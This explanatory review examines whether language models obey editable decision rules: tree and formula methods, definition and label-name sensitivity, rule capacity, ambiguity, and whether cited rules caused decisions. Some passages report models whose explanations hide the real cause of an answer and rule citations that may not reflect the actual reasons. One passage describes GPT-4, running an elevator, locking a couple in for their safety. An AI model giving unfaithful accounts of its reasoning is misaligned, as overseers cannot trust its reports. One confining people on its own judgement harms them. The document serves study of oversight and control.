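H is entropy, a measure of how mixed the correct decisions are. It is zero when every case in a group has the same decision and highest when the decisions are evenly split. A question is therefore useful if it sorts a mixed group into less mixed ones. At the end of each path, the program gives the decision most common among the training cases that arrived there.

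All four results below come from the same executing model, JEV.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| JEV gives the final decision directly | 68.23% |
| Tree built on another model's answers | 47.87% |
| Tree built on JEV's answers to 12 questions | 64.39% |
| The same, after one round of additional questions | 67.70% |

The best tree uses about three questions per case and is only about half a point less accurate than the direct method. The other model's tree is more than 20 points worse. The two models' answers to a single question on the same 5,243 training cases show why.

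| Answer | Earlier model | JEV |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 199 | 2,156 |
| No | 5,044 | 1,843 |
| Unknown | 0 | 1,244 |

Suppose a tree built for the earlier model starts with this question. Nearly all the training cases go down the "no" branch, so the builder chooses the later questions there to suit almost the whole dataset. The builder has only 199 unusual cases for the "yes" branch and none for the "unknown" branch. When JEV replaces the earlier model, 41% of cases go down the "yes" branch and 24% down the "unknown" branch, where the builder chose the questions and final decisions for different cases, or without any cases to go on. The program therefore gets the wrong result even though it follows the tree perfectly.

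Rebuilding the tree solved most of the problem, but Gao and colleagues also changed the pool of questions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the branches. Rebuilding also means that a reviewer who had approved individual paths in the old tree would have to start again. In the test cases, one round of additional questions corrected 975 wrong decisions and made 701 correct ones wrong. Accuracy rose by 3.3 points, but these changes affected a fifth of all decisions.

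### What separate questions make visible

Although a tree is fragile in this way, it shows where a decision went wrong. Gao and colleagues used another SemTree to sort bank customers' messages by purpose, a task where they could work out the correct answer to every question in the tree. The first tree made 553 wrong decisions, and 542 of them included at least one wrong answer along the path. The team adjusted the thresholds for accepting an answer, reworded 14 questions and retrained the answering model on 83 corrected answers. Accuracy rose from 82.04% to 86.16%.

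Splitting a judgement into two questions can also change the result. JEV first received the rule about height claims in shop listings as a single question covering both the prohibition and the exemption for children's development. It found all 18 violations in 65 listings but also flagged 24 innocent ones. With separate questions for the claim and the exemption, it flagged only five innocent listings but missed three violations, all because of its answer about the exemption. A platform that cares most about missed violations might prefer the single question, but with two questions its staff know which answer to examine.

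Reading the tree can also reveal unnecessary questions. In the tree for written rules, two questions lead to the same decision whatever the answer, and the system asked them in 1,786 of the test cases. A reviewer can tell by logic alone that deleting both would not change any decision, which is rare for an edit.

Older systems used similar trees. *Large Language Models are Interpretable Learners* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2024) built trees in which a model follows a short instruction at each branch, then moved the finished trees between models. One task used only symbols, with inputs such as "x1=A1; x2=B1; x3=C1", and a hidden set of rules determined the correct label.

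| Model used to build the tree | Accuracy with GPT-4 | Accuracy with GPT-3.5 | Accuracy with Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 99.5% | 74.5% | 57.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 87.5% | 89.8% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 79.2% | 75.5% | 80.8% |

When the inputs contained nothing to interpret, every tree worked best with the model that had built it. A short program could have applied the same rules to these inputs without error, so vague wording can't explain why the trees did worse with other models. These models date from 2023, and current ones would probably follow such instructions much more reliably. The pattern was less clear on descriptions of birds, where some trees did better with another model than with their own.

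### Combining rules with a formula or a model

Some rules are only evidence for a decision. A hotel review that gives few details may be fake, for example, but one rule about missing details can't settle the matter. *RLIE* therefore separates the judgement of each rule from the way the rules combine. A model looks at one rule and one case at a time and answers +1 if the rule points to "yes", −1 if it points to "no", and 0 if it doesn't apply. Logistic regression then calculates

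probability of "yes" = σ(b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ).

Here z₁ to zₙ are the model's answers, w₁ to wₙ are weights learned from labelled cases, and b is a constant. The function σ turns the total into a probability between 0 and 1. A person can switch off a rule completely by setting its weight to zero.

*RLIE* compared this formula with three prompts that left the final decision to the model. The first contained the rules, the second added the weights, and the third also added the formula's answer. Accuracy averaged over six tasks, including detecting fake reviews and AI-written text, was as follows.

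| Final decision | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 73.5% | 71.4% | 69.7% |
| Model with the rules | 70.8% | 69.2% | 67.1% |
| Model with the rules and weights | 68.6% | 68.8% | 65.5% |
| Model with the rules, weights and formula's answer | 71.7% | 69.1% | 68.5% |

The formula did best on average with every model. Giving a model the weights made its decisions less accurate, perhaps because a number such as 0.039 means little outside the formula. The most surprising result is in the last row, where a model could have matched the formula by repeating its answer, but on average changed more right answers to wrong than wrong answers to right.

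This comparison favours the formula, because the search chose the rules and weights to suit the formula, and the formula uses up to ten separate judgements per case where a prompt uses one. The formula and the model with the rules alone also differ by only two or three points. Still, the results give a practical reason to keep weights out of prompts. An analyst who halves a weight in the formula can calculate the effect on every case for which she has the model's answers, but if she halves the same number in a prompt, she has to run the model again to find out whether it made any difference.

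The decision still depends on the model, which supplies every z in the formula. A new model that output +1 more often would change the totals, so the weights would probably need refitting, much as SemTree's branches do.

### Which rules survive a change of model

Written rules often work with models that did not help develop them. Badhe and Tiwari found that LEDGER's moderation rules raised the scores of two other models that carried them out. In *SAGE* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 evolved rules for planning storyboards, and the same rules improved the work of three other models by 8.1% to 21.2%. The weaker models gained most but still did not match the stronger ones.

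*From Failing to Passing* gives more detail, because it records which rules the search found for each model. The rules reword programming problems before a model tries to solve them. The search ran four times, with two models and two sets of problems.

| Where the rule emerged | Example |
|---|---|
| In all four searches | Write mathematical symbols in plain English |
| Only in the searches for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Put the names of variables in code formatting |
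| Only in a search for Codestral-22B | Replace specialist terms with general ones |

The rules that emerged everywhere mostly remove ambiguity from the problem, which would help many readers. The formatting rule seems to compensate for a weakness of one small model. But the table shows only where the search found each rule. The formatting rule might also help Codestral, since nobody tested it alone with that model.

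Taken together, the rules evolved for Codestral also helped Claude Haiku 4.5. With them, it solved 26 of the 72 problems it had failed on one benchmark and 30 of 108 on another. When Haiku instead received its own faulty code and an error message, it solved 20 and 22. But GPT-4o-mini applied the rules to reword the problems, and Haiku only read the reworded versions, so these tests don't show what happens when a new model has to interpret the rules.

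LEDGER was put to that test, and its rules still worked, while SemTree's tree failed badly. This is probably because SemTree relies more on each of the executing model's answers. If a new model classifies one of LEDGER's rules as irrelevant, it can still reach a sensible decision from another rule or the official policy. SemTree's program has to act on every answer, so if a new model answers "yes" where the old one answered "no", the case goes down a different branch and never returns.

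A language model can work around an unsuitable rule in a prompt. This flexibility helps the prompt keep working with a new model, but it also weakens a person's control, because the model can work around a correct rule too. In a tree, an edited branch does exactly what its author wrote, provided the answers leading to it are right. None of these studies tested whether a single edit changed the same cases under a new model.

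### What code gives up

Code can test only what someone has recorded or a program can calculate from the case. At the returns desk, code can check whether 30 days have passed, but staff or a model must read a customer's explanation and enter an answer before the code can check whether the customer had a good reason for being late.

The logistics program had this weakness. It wrongly approved 23 of the 139 appeals, and the versions of the rules that ran in prompts rejected 22 of those. Many of these cases depended on a rule that nobody had added to the program: reject an appeal if an earlier audit has settled the point and the appellant offers no new evidence that would overturn the finding. Zha and colleagues explain that the rule would have added less than two points of accuracy on the main benchmark, below their threshold for an edit, but about six points on the 139 appeals. The rule would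 also be difficult to write as code. A program can record that an earlier audit exists, but deciding whether a new photograph or statement would overturn it takes judgement.

Grari, Arni and colleagues (2025) make a more general comparison in *ACT*. Their system builds a tree of yes-or-no questions that a model answers, such as whether a patient reports coughing up blood. They compared it with RuleFit, an older method that uses rules about how often particular words appear and needs no language model.

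| Task | Tree of questions, average of four models | RuleFit |
|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? | 95.1% | 75.2% |
| Is an email spam? | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| Is a prompt trying to bypass a model's safeguards? | 93.4% | 96.8% |
| Does a patient have tuberculosis or an allergy? | 72.8% | 80.2% |

Code performed much worse than a language model on film reviews, where irony and negation can reverse the meaning of a word. It performed better on the medical descriptions, where particular symptoms are strong clues. However, the RuleFit rules that code applies exactly take forms such as "nasal ≤ 0.238", which a doctor could hardly review. The questions given to the language model are readable, but Grari and colleagues warn that its answers can still be inconsistent or invented.

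A system can use a language model to read the input and code to make the decision. *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (2026) tested this with technical reports written in prose. Three small models each converted 30 reports into structured fields without an error. A conventional search then used the fields to recover a hidden exception to a shared rule, and the result changed none of the 248,832 decisions belonging to other parties. When the researchers put one error into the fields, the search still found the right exception in 318 of 337 cases.

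Small models did much worse when they wrote the exception themselves. Two of them left out the same condition, which caused 1,575 wrong decisions. Their versions matched every available record, so testing on those records could not have revealed the mistake. The experiment is small, with one run per model, but it suggests that a model that reads a case reliably can still be unreliable at writing the rule for it.

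In this design, a model at the returns desk would read the customer's message and fill in the damage field, with the customer's words stored beside it. The manager could correct the field for the jacket without changing the rules, or edit a rule knowing that the program would apply it exactly. If the shop later changed the model, she would need to check the fields again but could leave the rules as they were.

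## Does the model follow the words of a rule, and is the rule it cites the real reason?

A program that carries out rules always obeys their text and can record which rule it used. A language model with the same rules in its prompt may instead decide a case from associations it learned in training, regardless of the rule, and it may cite a rule that did not affect the decision. One failure can occur without the other. For example, the returns desk's model might obey the damage rule every time but sometimes cite the refund rule by mistake. Or it might cite the damage rule for every broken item it replaces, although it would have replaced those items without any rules in its prompt.

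### Swapping one definition for another

Much of the evidence on whether models follow the words of a rule comes from social scientists, who increasingly use language models to label texts. A researcher writes a codebook, which defines each label, and puts it in the model's prompt. Each definition works like a condition-action rule, such as "if a news report meets these conditions, label it a protest."

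Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, had three models label the same texts under competing definitions from published datasets and studies. The rest of the prompt stayed the same. For each text, the model answered "include", "exclude" or "indeterminate". Rewording a prompt can alter a model's answers even when the meaning stays the same, so they also paraphrased some definitions and compared two figures:

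- **definition sensitivity**, the share of texts whose label differs between two competing definitions
- **the paraphrase floor**, the share of texts whose label differs between two wordings of one definition

In each cell below, definition sensitivity comes first and the paraphrase floor second.

| Concept | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen 3.6 27B | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protest | 39.5%, 5.6% | 44.1%, 8.7% | 47.1%, 12.0% |
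| Terrorism | 41.1%, 13.8% | 22.1%, 10.9% | 38.8%, 13.9% |
| Climate contrarianism | 19.9%, 7.6% | 30.4%, 11.8% | 21.0%, 11.8% |
| Hate speech | 3.4%, 1.6% | 5.0%, 2.2% | 2.9%, 1.4% |

In every comparison, a competing definition changed more labels on average than a paraphrase did, so the definition's content affected the decisions. The figures are low for hate speech partly because the models found almost none in those texts under any definition, and high for protest partly because Mamaev and colleagues deliberately included borderline cases.

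One of their comparisons closely resembles an ordinary rule edit. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, dropped labour strikes from its definition between 2021 and 2024. In one event, dozens of nurses picketed a hospital at the start of a strike. All three models included it under the old definition and excluded it under the new one. The table covers all 3,249 protest texts.

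| Model | Include to exclude | Exclude to include | Labels changed in any way | Paraphrase floor for protest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 264 | 10 | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Qwen | 284 | 8 | 13.0% | 8.7% |
| Sonnet | 309 | 14 | 20.3% | 12.0% |

The edit mostly changed decisions in the intended direction, with more than 20 new exclusions for every new inclusion. But in total it changed only about 1.5 to 1.7 times as many decisions as paraphrasing alone did, although the paraphrases were of two other protest definitions. Someone who narrows a rule can therefore expect some decisions to change merely because the wording is different.

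The models also applied definitions inconsistently. One definition of assassination includes attempts, and a stricter version adds that the target must die, so any report that meets the stricter version also meets the broader one. Yet of the reports a model included under the stricter version, it left out between 4.5% and 9.6% under the broader one. Misunderstanding is unlikely to explain this, because each model correctly answered at least 48 of 50 questions about what the protest and assassination definitions required.

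### When a label's name outweighs its definition

Rival definitions of protest all describe something most people would call a protest. A harder test attaches a familiar name to an unfamiliar definition. *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) includes such a test to find out whether models rely too heavily on label names.

Words like "rally" are common in a model's training texts, so the name alone can suggest which reports the label fits. The name and the definition normally lead to the same answer, so a high accuracy score can't show which of them the model used. Swapping the definitions of two labels makes the name and the definition lead to different answers. If the definition of a march appears under the name "rally", a model that follows the written definition should label marches "rally".

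In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026), Mishra, Gupta and colleagues gave every definition in three codebooks a different label and counted how often models followed the new pairing.

| Texts | Mistral 7B: new pairing | Mistral 7B: original pairing | Llama 3.3 70B: new pairing | Llama 3.3 70B: original pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protests in the United States | 10.8% | 55.8% | 24.5% | 57.0% |
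| Political violence in Pakistan | 12.9% | 20.9% | 24.5% | 45.0% |
| Party manifestos | 3.2% | 30.3% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

The remaining answers matched neither pairing or were invalid. The Mistral figures are averages over ten rearrangements and 1,000 documents, while the Llama figures come from one rearrangement and 200 documents. Both models used the original meanings of the names far more often than they followed the text they were given.

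Mishra and colleagues made this problem worse when they fine-tuned two small models on documents that people had labelled under the original codebooks. Accuracy under those codebooks improved in all six combinations of model and dataset. Under the rearranged codebooks, though, the models gave the original label 4.6 to 29.4 percentage points more often than before fine-tuning. They followed the new definitions reliably more often in only one combination, by 2.0 points. An organisation that fine-tunes its executing model on past decisions may therefore get more accurate decisions without making the model respond any better to edits.

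Worked examples can also override a definition. When the Pakistan codebook's definitions changed but the examples in the prompt kept their old labels, Llama 3.3 70B had an F1 score of 0.392 against the new meanings (averaged with more weight for common labels). Relabelling the same examples to match raised the score to 0.793. Rules in SPO4SOP's rulebook contain examples too, so anyone who edits one should check that its examples still agree with it.

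*When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) shows that definitions matter much more when the category names don't contradict them. Models classified political events under detailed rules. For example, a prisoner who announces a hunger strike is threatening, one who goes on hunger strike is protesting, and one who ends the strike after negotiations is yielding. When the researchers replaced the category names with placeholders such as "LABEL_1", models with short definitions scored 0.566, compared with 0.152 for models with only labelled examples. When they instead swapped the original names between categories, the score with short definitions fell to 0.105. Some of that fall may come from contradictory instructions, because parts of the prompt still used the names in their original sense.

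It therefore helps to choose names that fit the rule. If the manager wants the damage rule to cover the radio that won't switch on, calling the category "faulty or damaged" will probably work better than redefining "damaged" in a clause.

He, Brandt and colleagues also reversed the order of the codebook's entries, which should not have mattered because the entries had no order of priority. With the most detailed codebook, 21.2% of the answers changed, but accuracy only moved from 61.9% to 62.5% because nearly as many answers went from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Detailed guidance still helped, raising macro-F1 from 0.457 with names alone to 0.633.

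These results are less encouraging than those of Mamaev and colleagues, who used newer models and definitions that scholars defend. The experiments with exchanged names used older or smaller models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and definitions that nobody would write in practice. It is unclear how much each difference matters. Current models probably follow a sensible edit most of the time, and edits that give an ordinary word an unusual meaning need the closest checking.

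### Definitions in moderation policies

Slurs have especially strong associations, but members of a targeted group sometimes reclaim one to express pride or friendship. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested whether written definitions help models distinguish reclaimed from derogatory use. They ran models with and without the definitions on 300 posts that members of the affected communities had labelled.

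The definitions raised F1 for reclaimed use by 0.11 to 0.27 for GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and two moderation systems, but lowered it for Llama 3 and WildChat. ShieldGemma, one of the systems that improved, estimates the probability that a post breaks a written policy. Adding a sentence that exempted reclaimed language lowered this probability by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts, as intended, but also by 0.06 for derogatory posts, which the policy was still meant to forbid.

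Chance and Chang could not steer two other moderation systems, LlamaGuard 3 and WildGuard, through the prompt. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post as harmful. When training has fixed a system's policy in this way, rewriting the policy document does not change its decisions.

### How many rules a model can follow at once

Compliance falls as the number of instructions grows. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews the research, including IFScale, a 2025 test in which models write a business report that must include up to 500 specified words. When given 500 words, the best of 20 models included 68% of them. Most errors were omissions. With 150 to 200 instructions, models missed those near the end of the list noticeably more often than those near the beginning.

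Newer models still have this problem. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, between 10 and 160 rules that a program could check, such as word limits and forbidden words. By 80 rules, no model produced a single response that obeyed them all, whether the rules were presented as a list, a table or prose.

A model may obey most rules most of the time even if none of its responses obeys all of them. If it obeys each rule with probability p, independently of the others, it obeys all n rules with probability pⁿ. At 95% per rule, it would obey all of 10 rules in about 60% of responses, but all of 80 rules in fewer than 2%.

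In these tests every rule applies to every response, but a customer's return usually fits only one or two decision rules, which the model has to find. Kutomanov's own experiment is closer to this task. Each of his rules replaces one word with another wherever it occurs in a meaningless text, so a rule matters only when its word appears. GPT-4o mini could handle 37 or 38 such rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly, but only 18 or 19 when every word in the text needed replacing.

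GPT-4o mini is an old, small model, and swapping words takes no judgement, so these numbers are not limits for rule sets in use today. Still, they suggest that the 10 or 11 rules in LEDGER's prompts are easy for a model to keep track of, while the 62 rules that Trace2Policy started with could be hard. A model that overlooks one rule in a long list may still reach a plausible decision using another, and nobody would notice unless they knew which rule should have applied.

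### When the text has more than one meaning

A model can only obey a rule if the rule has a settled meaning. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4 operated an elevator under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to harm people or, through inaction, let them come to harm. After a passenger mentioned a lockdown because of a deadly virus, a couple asked to go to the lobby, and GPT-4 locked them in the elevator for their safety. It later let them out because it reasoned that keeping them there might do more harm than good. Both decisions are defensible readings of the same law.

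To measure such ambiguity, He, Nadeem and colleagues have a panel of interpreters judge whether something complies with a rule, then calculate the entropy of the judgements, the same measure that SemTree uses to choose its questions. For a yes-or-no judgement,

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p),

where p is the share of the panel that answers "yes". A nine-to-one split gives 0.47, and an even split gives the maximum of 1.

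They tested two remedies borrowed from law. One revises the ambiguous rule, as a legislature or agency might. The other keeps the rule but tells the model how to interpret it, much as courts use general principles to read statutes. Both significantly reduced disagreement on 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

Agreement does not show that a revision kept the rule's original sense. Suppose ten interpreters consider whether the damage rule covers the radio that won't switch on:

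| Wording | Interpreters who say the rule covers the radio | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| "If the item arrived damaged" | 5 of 10 | 1 |
| "If the item arrived with visible damage" | 0 of 10 | 0 |
| "If the item arrived with visible damage or does not work" | 10 of 10 | 0 |

Both revisions remove all the disagreement, but they lead to opposite decisions. An optimiser model that searched only for low entropy would score them equally. The manager has to decide what the rule is for, and she can then use the measure to check whether her wording expresses that purpose clearly.

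People may not agree on the right decision either. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two models applied the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky. When the models disagreed, two of the researchers independently judged which had made the better decision. The researchers' agreement was only 0.27, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. So when a model decides such a case differently from its owner, it may still be following the text as faithfully as anyone could.

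Some cases lack a fact that a rule requires. One definition of protest in the study by Mamaev and colleagues requires at least 50 people, but news reports often omit the crowd's size. Gemma answered "indeterminate" for 18.6% to 63.2% of the same texts, depending on the definition of protest. If a rule set allows only "yes" or "no", the model has to guess in these cases unless the set includes a rule for missing information.

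### What a rule citation shows

The models that execute LEDGER's rules rarely leave the citation field empty. The citation rate was lowest for consumer contracts, at 88%, and the remaining 12% were terms that no learned rule covered and that the model treated as fair by default.

But the citations are the model's own reports and don't prove that the cited rule caused the decision. Badhe and Tiwari report that edits to a rule "primarily" affect cases where the model cites it, but they publish no figures for this, and "primarily" could mean 55% of the changes or 95%.

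Their record of the ten hate-speech rules allows a partial check, because it compares decisions with and without the whole learned rule set. The totals below add up the entries for all ten rules, so some posts count twice because the model cited two rules for them.

| Decision on the cited post | Citations | Share | Did the learned rules change the verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with and without the learned rules | 306 | 57% | No |
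| Fix or regression | 117 | 22% | Yes |
| Wrong with and without the learned rules | 114 | 21% | Unknown, as the wrong label may differ |

So in more than half of the citations, the model would have given the same verdict without any of the ten rules. In an extreme case, the model cited the rule against dehumanising a protected group 67 times without a single fix or regression. Those citations may still be accurate, because the official policy also forbids dehumanising language and could have produced the same verdicts by itself. But a reviewer who saw 67 citations might easily overestimate the rule's effect on the verdicts.

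Under LEDGER's prompt, the model writes a one-sentence rationale, then the rule citation, then the verdict. Each word a model writes depends on the words before it, so the citation can influence the verdict. If the verdict came first, the citation could only be an explanation after the fact. Even with the citation first, the cited rule may not be the real reason for the verdict, because the model may already be more likely to give one verdict before it picks a rule.

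In the Bluesky study, the two models cited similar rules when they agreed on a decision and different ones when they disagreed. This pattern would appear whether the rules determined the decisions or each model decided in some other way and then picked a rule to match.

The wording of an explanation is even weaker evidence, because a model can repeat a rule's language without applying the rule. When Chance and Chang added their definitions to the prompt, the explanations used many words from those definitions, whichever verdict the models gave. The word "reclamatory", which appeared only in the longer prompt, became the most distinctive word in explanations of why one slur was derogatory.

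Researchers have studied this problem for longer in models' step-by-step reasoning. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues rearranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the right answer was always "(A)". Models then chose "(A)" more often for new questions, but their explanations gave other reasons and almost never mentioned the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues added hints to questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%.

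These experiments start from a known cause and test whether the model mentions it. Rule citations need the opposite test, because the model has already named a cause and we don't know whether it had any effect.

### Deleting and reversing the cited rule

Suppose a model handles a store's returns using a prompt, and the manager has exempted damaged items from the final-sale rule. The model replaces a cracked lamp and cites the damage rule. The most direct way to find out whether that rule is the real reason is to delete or reverse it and run the same case again.

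| Damage rule in the prompt | Outcome for the lamp if the model follows the text | Outcome if the model replaces broken items regardless |
|---|---|---|
| If the item arrived damaged, replace it. | Replace | Replace |
| (Deleted) | Pass to staff | Replace |
| If the item arrived damaged, refuse the return. | Refuse | Replace |

The manager can't tell the two explanations apart using the original prompt, but she can using the edited ones. If the lamp goes to staff after she deletes the damage rule, the rule was necessary for the replacement. If the model still replaces the lamp, she should try the reversed rule before she dismisses the citation. A model might replace broken items by default but refuse when a rule tells it to. In that case the original rule was redundant, but she can still control the outcome by editing it.

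A second rule can also hide the effect of deleting the first. If the customer received the wrong lamp and it arrived cracked, the wrong-item rule requires a replacement too, so deleting the damage rule would not change the decision, even though the citation was accurate. After that deletion, the model should cite the wrong-item rule instead, and deleting both rules should send the case to staff.

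The reversed rule is also an imperfect test, because refusing all damaged goods is such an odd policy that a model might treat it as a mistake. "If the item arrived damaged, pass it to staff" is a fairer test of whether the model follows edits, because the shop might really make this one.

One lamp is not enough, because models sometimes change their answers for no reason. Mamaev and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5 labelled a batch of 50 short claims "indeterminate" and, given the same batch and prompt again, labelled all 50 "exclude". The manager therefore needs to rerun the unedited prompt as well. Suppose she does this for 200 returns, 40 of which the model replaced while citing the damage rule:

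| Change to the prompt | Outcomes that change among the 40 that cited the rule | Outcomes that change among the other 160 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 |
| Delete the damage rule | 28 | 5 |
| Reverse the damage rule | 34 | 6 |

Two different percentages follow from the deletion:

- share of citing cases that depend on the rule = 28 ÷ 40 = 70%
- share of changed cases that had cited the rule = 28 ÷ (28 + 5) = 85%

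Badhe and Tiwari's claim is about the second percentage, which the manager can use to decide where to look for the effects of an edit. It can be high even when the first percentage, which measures how often the outcome depended on the rule the model cited, is low. This would happen with a rule that the model cites constantly but seldom needs.

Reversing the damage rule changed the decision in at least six of the 12 returns where deleting it had made no difference. The model does follow the rule in those cases, even though it would have made the same decision without it. In the six returns that the reversal didn't change, the model kept replacing items even though the reversed rule told it to refuse them. The manager should read those six first, because another edit to the same rule may not change them either.

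## Can people predict and correct behaviour by editing rules?

People can usually predict what a short rule set will decide, and they can sometimes repair a fault they can describe exactly. They are worse at choosing numerical cut-offs and at predicting how an edit will affect cases they did not have in mind. Most of the evidence comes from small studies, some of which asked people for their opinions of the rules but did not test what happened when people edited them.

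### Feeling in control and being in control

The returns desk manager could feel in control because she believes that her edits work, even if they don't. Vaccaro, Huang and colleagues showed in *The Illusion of Control* (2018) that people can make this mistake. They gave people settings for adjusting a social media feed, and some of the settings worked only at random. People were more satisfied with the feed when they had settings, whether or not the settings worked, and they often blamed themselves when the feed was not what they expected.

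People's ratings of decision rules could be misleading in the same way. Ma and colleagues asked ten practitioners to compare two methods of classifying agents' runs as safe or unsafe, one using rules evolved by AutoSpec and the other using a language model. Each practitioner had more than a year's experience developing or deploying machine learning systems. For each of four runs, they saw a record of what the agent did, the correct label, and each method's explanation of its decision. They then rated both methods from 1 to 5.

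| Question | AutoSpec's rules | Language-model classifier |
|---|---|---|
| How easy is it to understand the decision? | 4.97 | 3.45 |
| How easy would it be to modify the method to improve it? | 4.83 | 2.73 |
| How confident would you be in deploying it? | 4.80 | 2.77 |

The practitioners preferred the rules in 101 of 120 comparisons and rated the two methods equally in the other 19. The gap was widest for ease of modification. Practitioners suggested exact changes to single rules, but they doubted they could safely correct the classifier by changing its prompt. One worried that a few changes might accidentally unblock dangerous calls.

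This is good evidence that practitioners like the rules, but Ma and colleagues report no test of the suggested edits, so it is only weak evidence that practitioners could control the rules. An edit that looks right can still fail, for example because a second rule flags the same run. Each suggestion could have been tested automatically on the 291 labelled runs in their data.

The study also made the task easier than it would be in practice, because the practitioners saw the correct label and never had to notice that a decision was wrong. Ten people rated four runs, giving 40 ratings per question. The ratings for understanding averaged 4.97, so nearly all of them were fives. Ratings this similar can't show which rules are harder to understand than others.

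An experiment on control has to measure whether people can predict what the system will do and how their edits affect cases they have not seen. Ratings do not measure either. For example, the manager could edit a rule, then mark which of 50 new returns she expects to have a different outcome before running the edited rules.

| | Outcome changes | Outcome stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| She expected a change | 6 | 2 |
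| She expected no change | 4 | 38 |

She is right about 44 of the 50 returns, or 88%. That sounds impressive, but someone who never expected any change would be right about 40 of them, or 80%. Two other figures are more useful:

- share of expected changes that happened = 6 ÷ (6 + 2) = 75%
- share of actual changes that she expected = 6 ÷ (6 + 4) = 60%

The four changes she did not expect are the worrying ones, because she had no chance to consider whether they were right. She would also need to know the correct outcome of each return to tell whether the edit did more good than harm. Existing studies mostly measure parts of this test separately. Some test how well people predict decisions, some test whether they notice errors, and some measure accuracy after people edit the rules.

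### Predicting what the rules will do

The largest study of prediction used a pricing formula instead of a rule set. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a formula. Some people saw how the formula worked, and others saw only the price it gave. The formula used either two facts about each apartment or eight. In the two-fact version, each bathroom added $350,000 and each square foot added $1,000.

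In the first two experiments, people guessed what price the formula would give before they saw the answer. Those who could see the two-fact formula guessed best, and those who could see the eight-fact formula guessed worst, even though they had more information than anyone else. Both formulas were fully visible, but few people can combine eight numbers in their heads.

Explanations can also improve predictions about a system that learns. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, built an email program called EluciDebug that sorts messages into folders such as hockey and baseball. For each message, the program displays the words that influenced its choice, and the user can change how much a word counts. With two folders, the calculation is

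odds of hockey = (hockey messages ÷ baseball messages) × (ratio for word 1) × (ratio for word 2) × …

The ratio for a word is its probability in the hockey folder divided by its probability in the baseball folder. Suppose the hockey folder holds twice as many messages as the baseball folder, and a new message contains only one word the program knows, "tiger", which is 1.5 times as common in baseball messages. The odds of hockey are 2 × (1 ÷ 1.5), or about 1.33, so the program classifies the message as hockey. A user who looked only at the word would predict baseball. EluciDebug's explanation therefore covers folder size as well as words.

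People who used EluciDebug understood the program 52% better than people who used a traditional system, and corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently. This result is more convincing than a set of ratings because, according to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of the field, Kulesza's studies measured understanding by asking people how the system would classify particular cases and why. An earlier study by Kulesza also found that the better people understood a system, the better they could make it do what they wanted, although human instructors had explained to them how it worked.

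Even a single plain rule can mislead its readers. In *Supporting Mental Model Accuracy in Trigger-Action Programming* (2015), Huang and Cakmak studied "if this happens, do that" rules for smart homes and online services, and found that people interpreted the same rules inconsistently. One source of confusion is that a trigger can be either a momentary event, such as rain starting, or a lasting state, such as rain falling. The returns desk's rule "If the manufacturer has recalled the item, refund it" has this problem. It could mean that the shop should refund every owner as soon as the recall begins, or that it should refund those who bring the item back.

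In *Editable XAI* (XAI stands for "explainable AI"), Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested whether people predict an AI system better after editing its rules. Their system, CoExplain, shows the reasoning of a small neural network as a flowchart of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a person is older than 40. The flowchart matched about 97% of the network's decisions. When a user edits the flowchart, CoExplain converts it into a new network that follows the edited version.

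The 43 participants came from a university and were 19 to 30 years old. Fifteen could only read the flowchart, 14 could edit it by hand, and 14 could edit it and ask the AI to suggest improvements. The three tasks were to judge whether a person has a high income, whether a house is expensive, and whether a patient has heart disease. In each task, participants predicted the AI's decision in 20 cases, first without the flowchart and then with it. The table shows the share of correct predictions with the flowchart in view.

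| Task | Could only read | Edited by hand | Edited with AI suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 77.1% | 87.5% | 91.9% |
| House prices | 61.9% | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Heart disease | 74.4% | 92.8% | 93.9% |

The groups that could edit also did better without the flowchart, getting 81% to 89% correct, compared with 61% to 67% for the groups that could only read. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the generation effect, the tendency to remember things better after producing them oneself. One participant said, "I know the rule well because I created it."

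The groups were predicting different systems, which could also explain the result. All participants began by studying a guideline rule learned from one set of data, while the original AI had learned from a different set with different patterns. The people who could only read predicted that original AI. The others used the guideline as a starting point for their own rules, which their AI then followed, so their AI had moved towards what they had already learned. A fourth group could have separated the two explanations by reading, without editing, a flowchart that already agreed with the guideline.

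### Noticing that a rule is wrong

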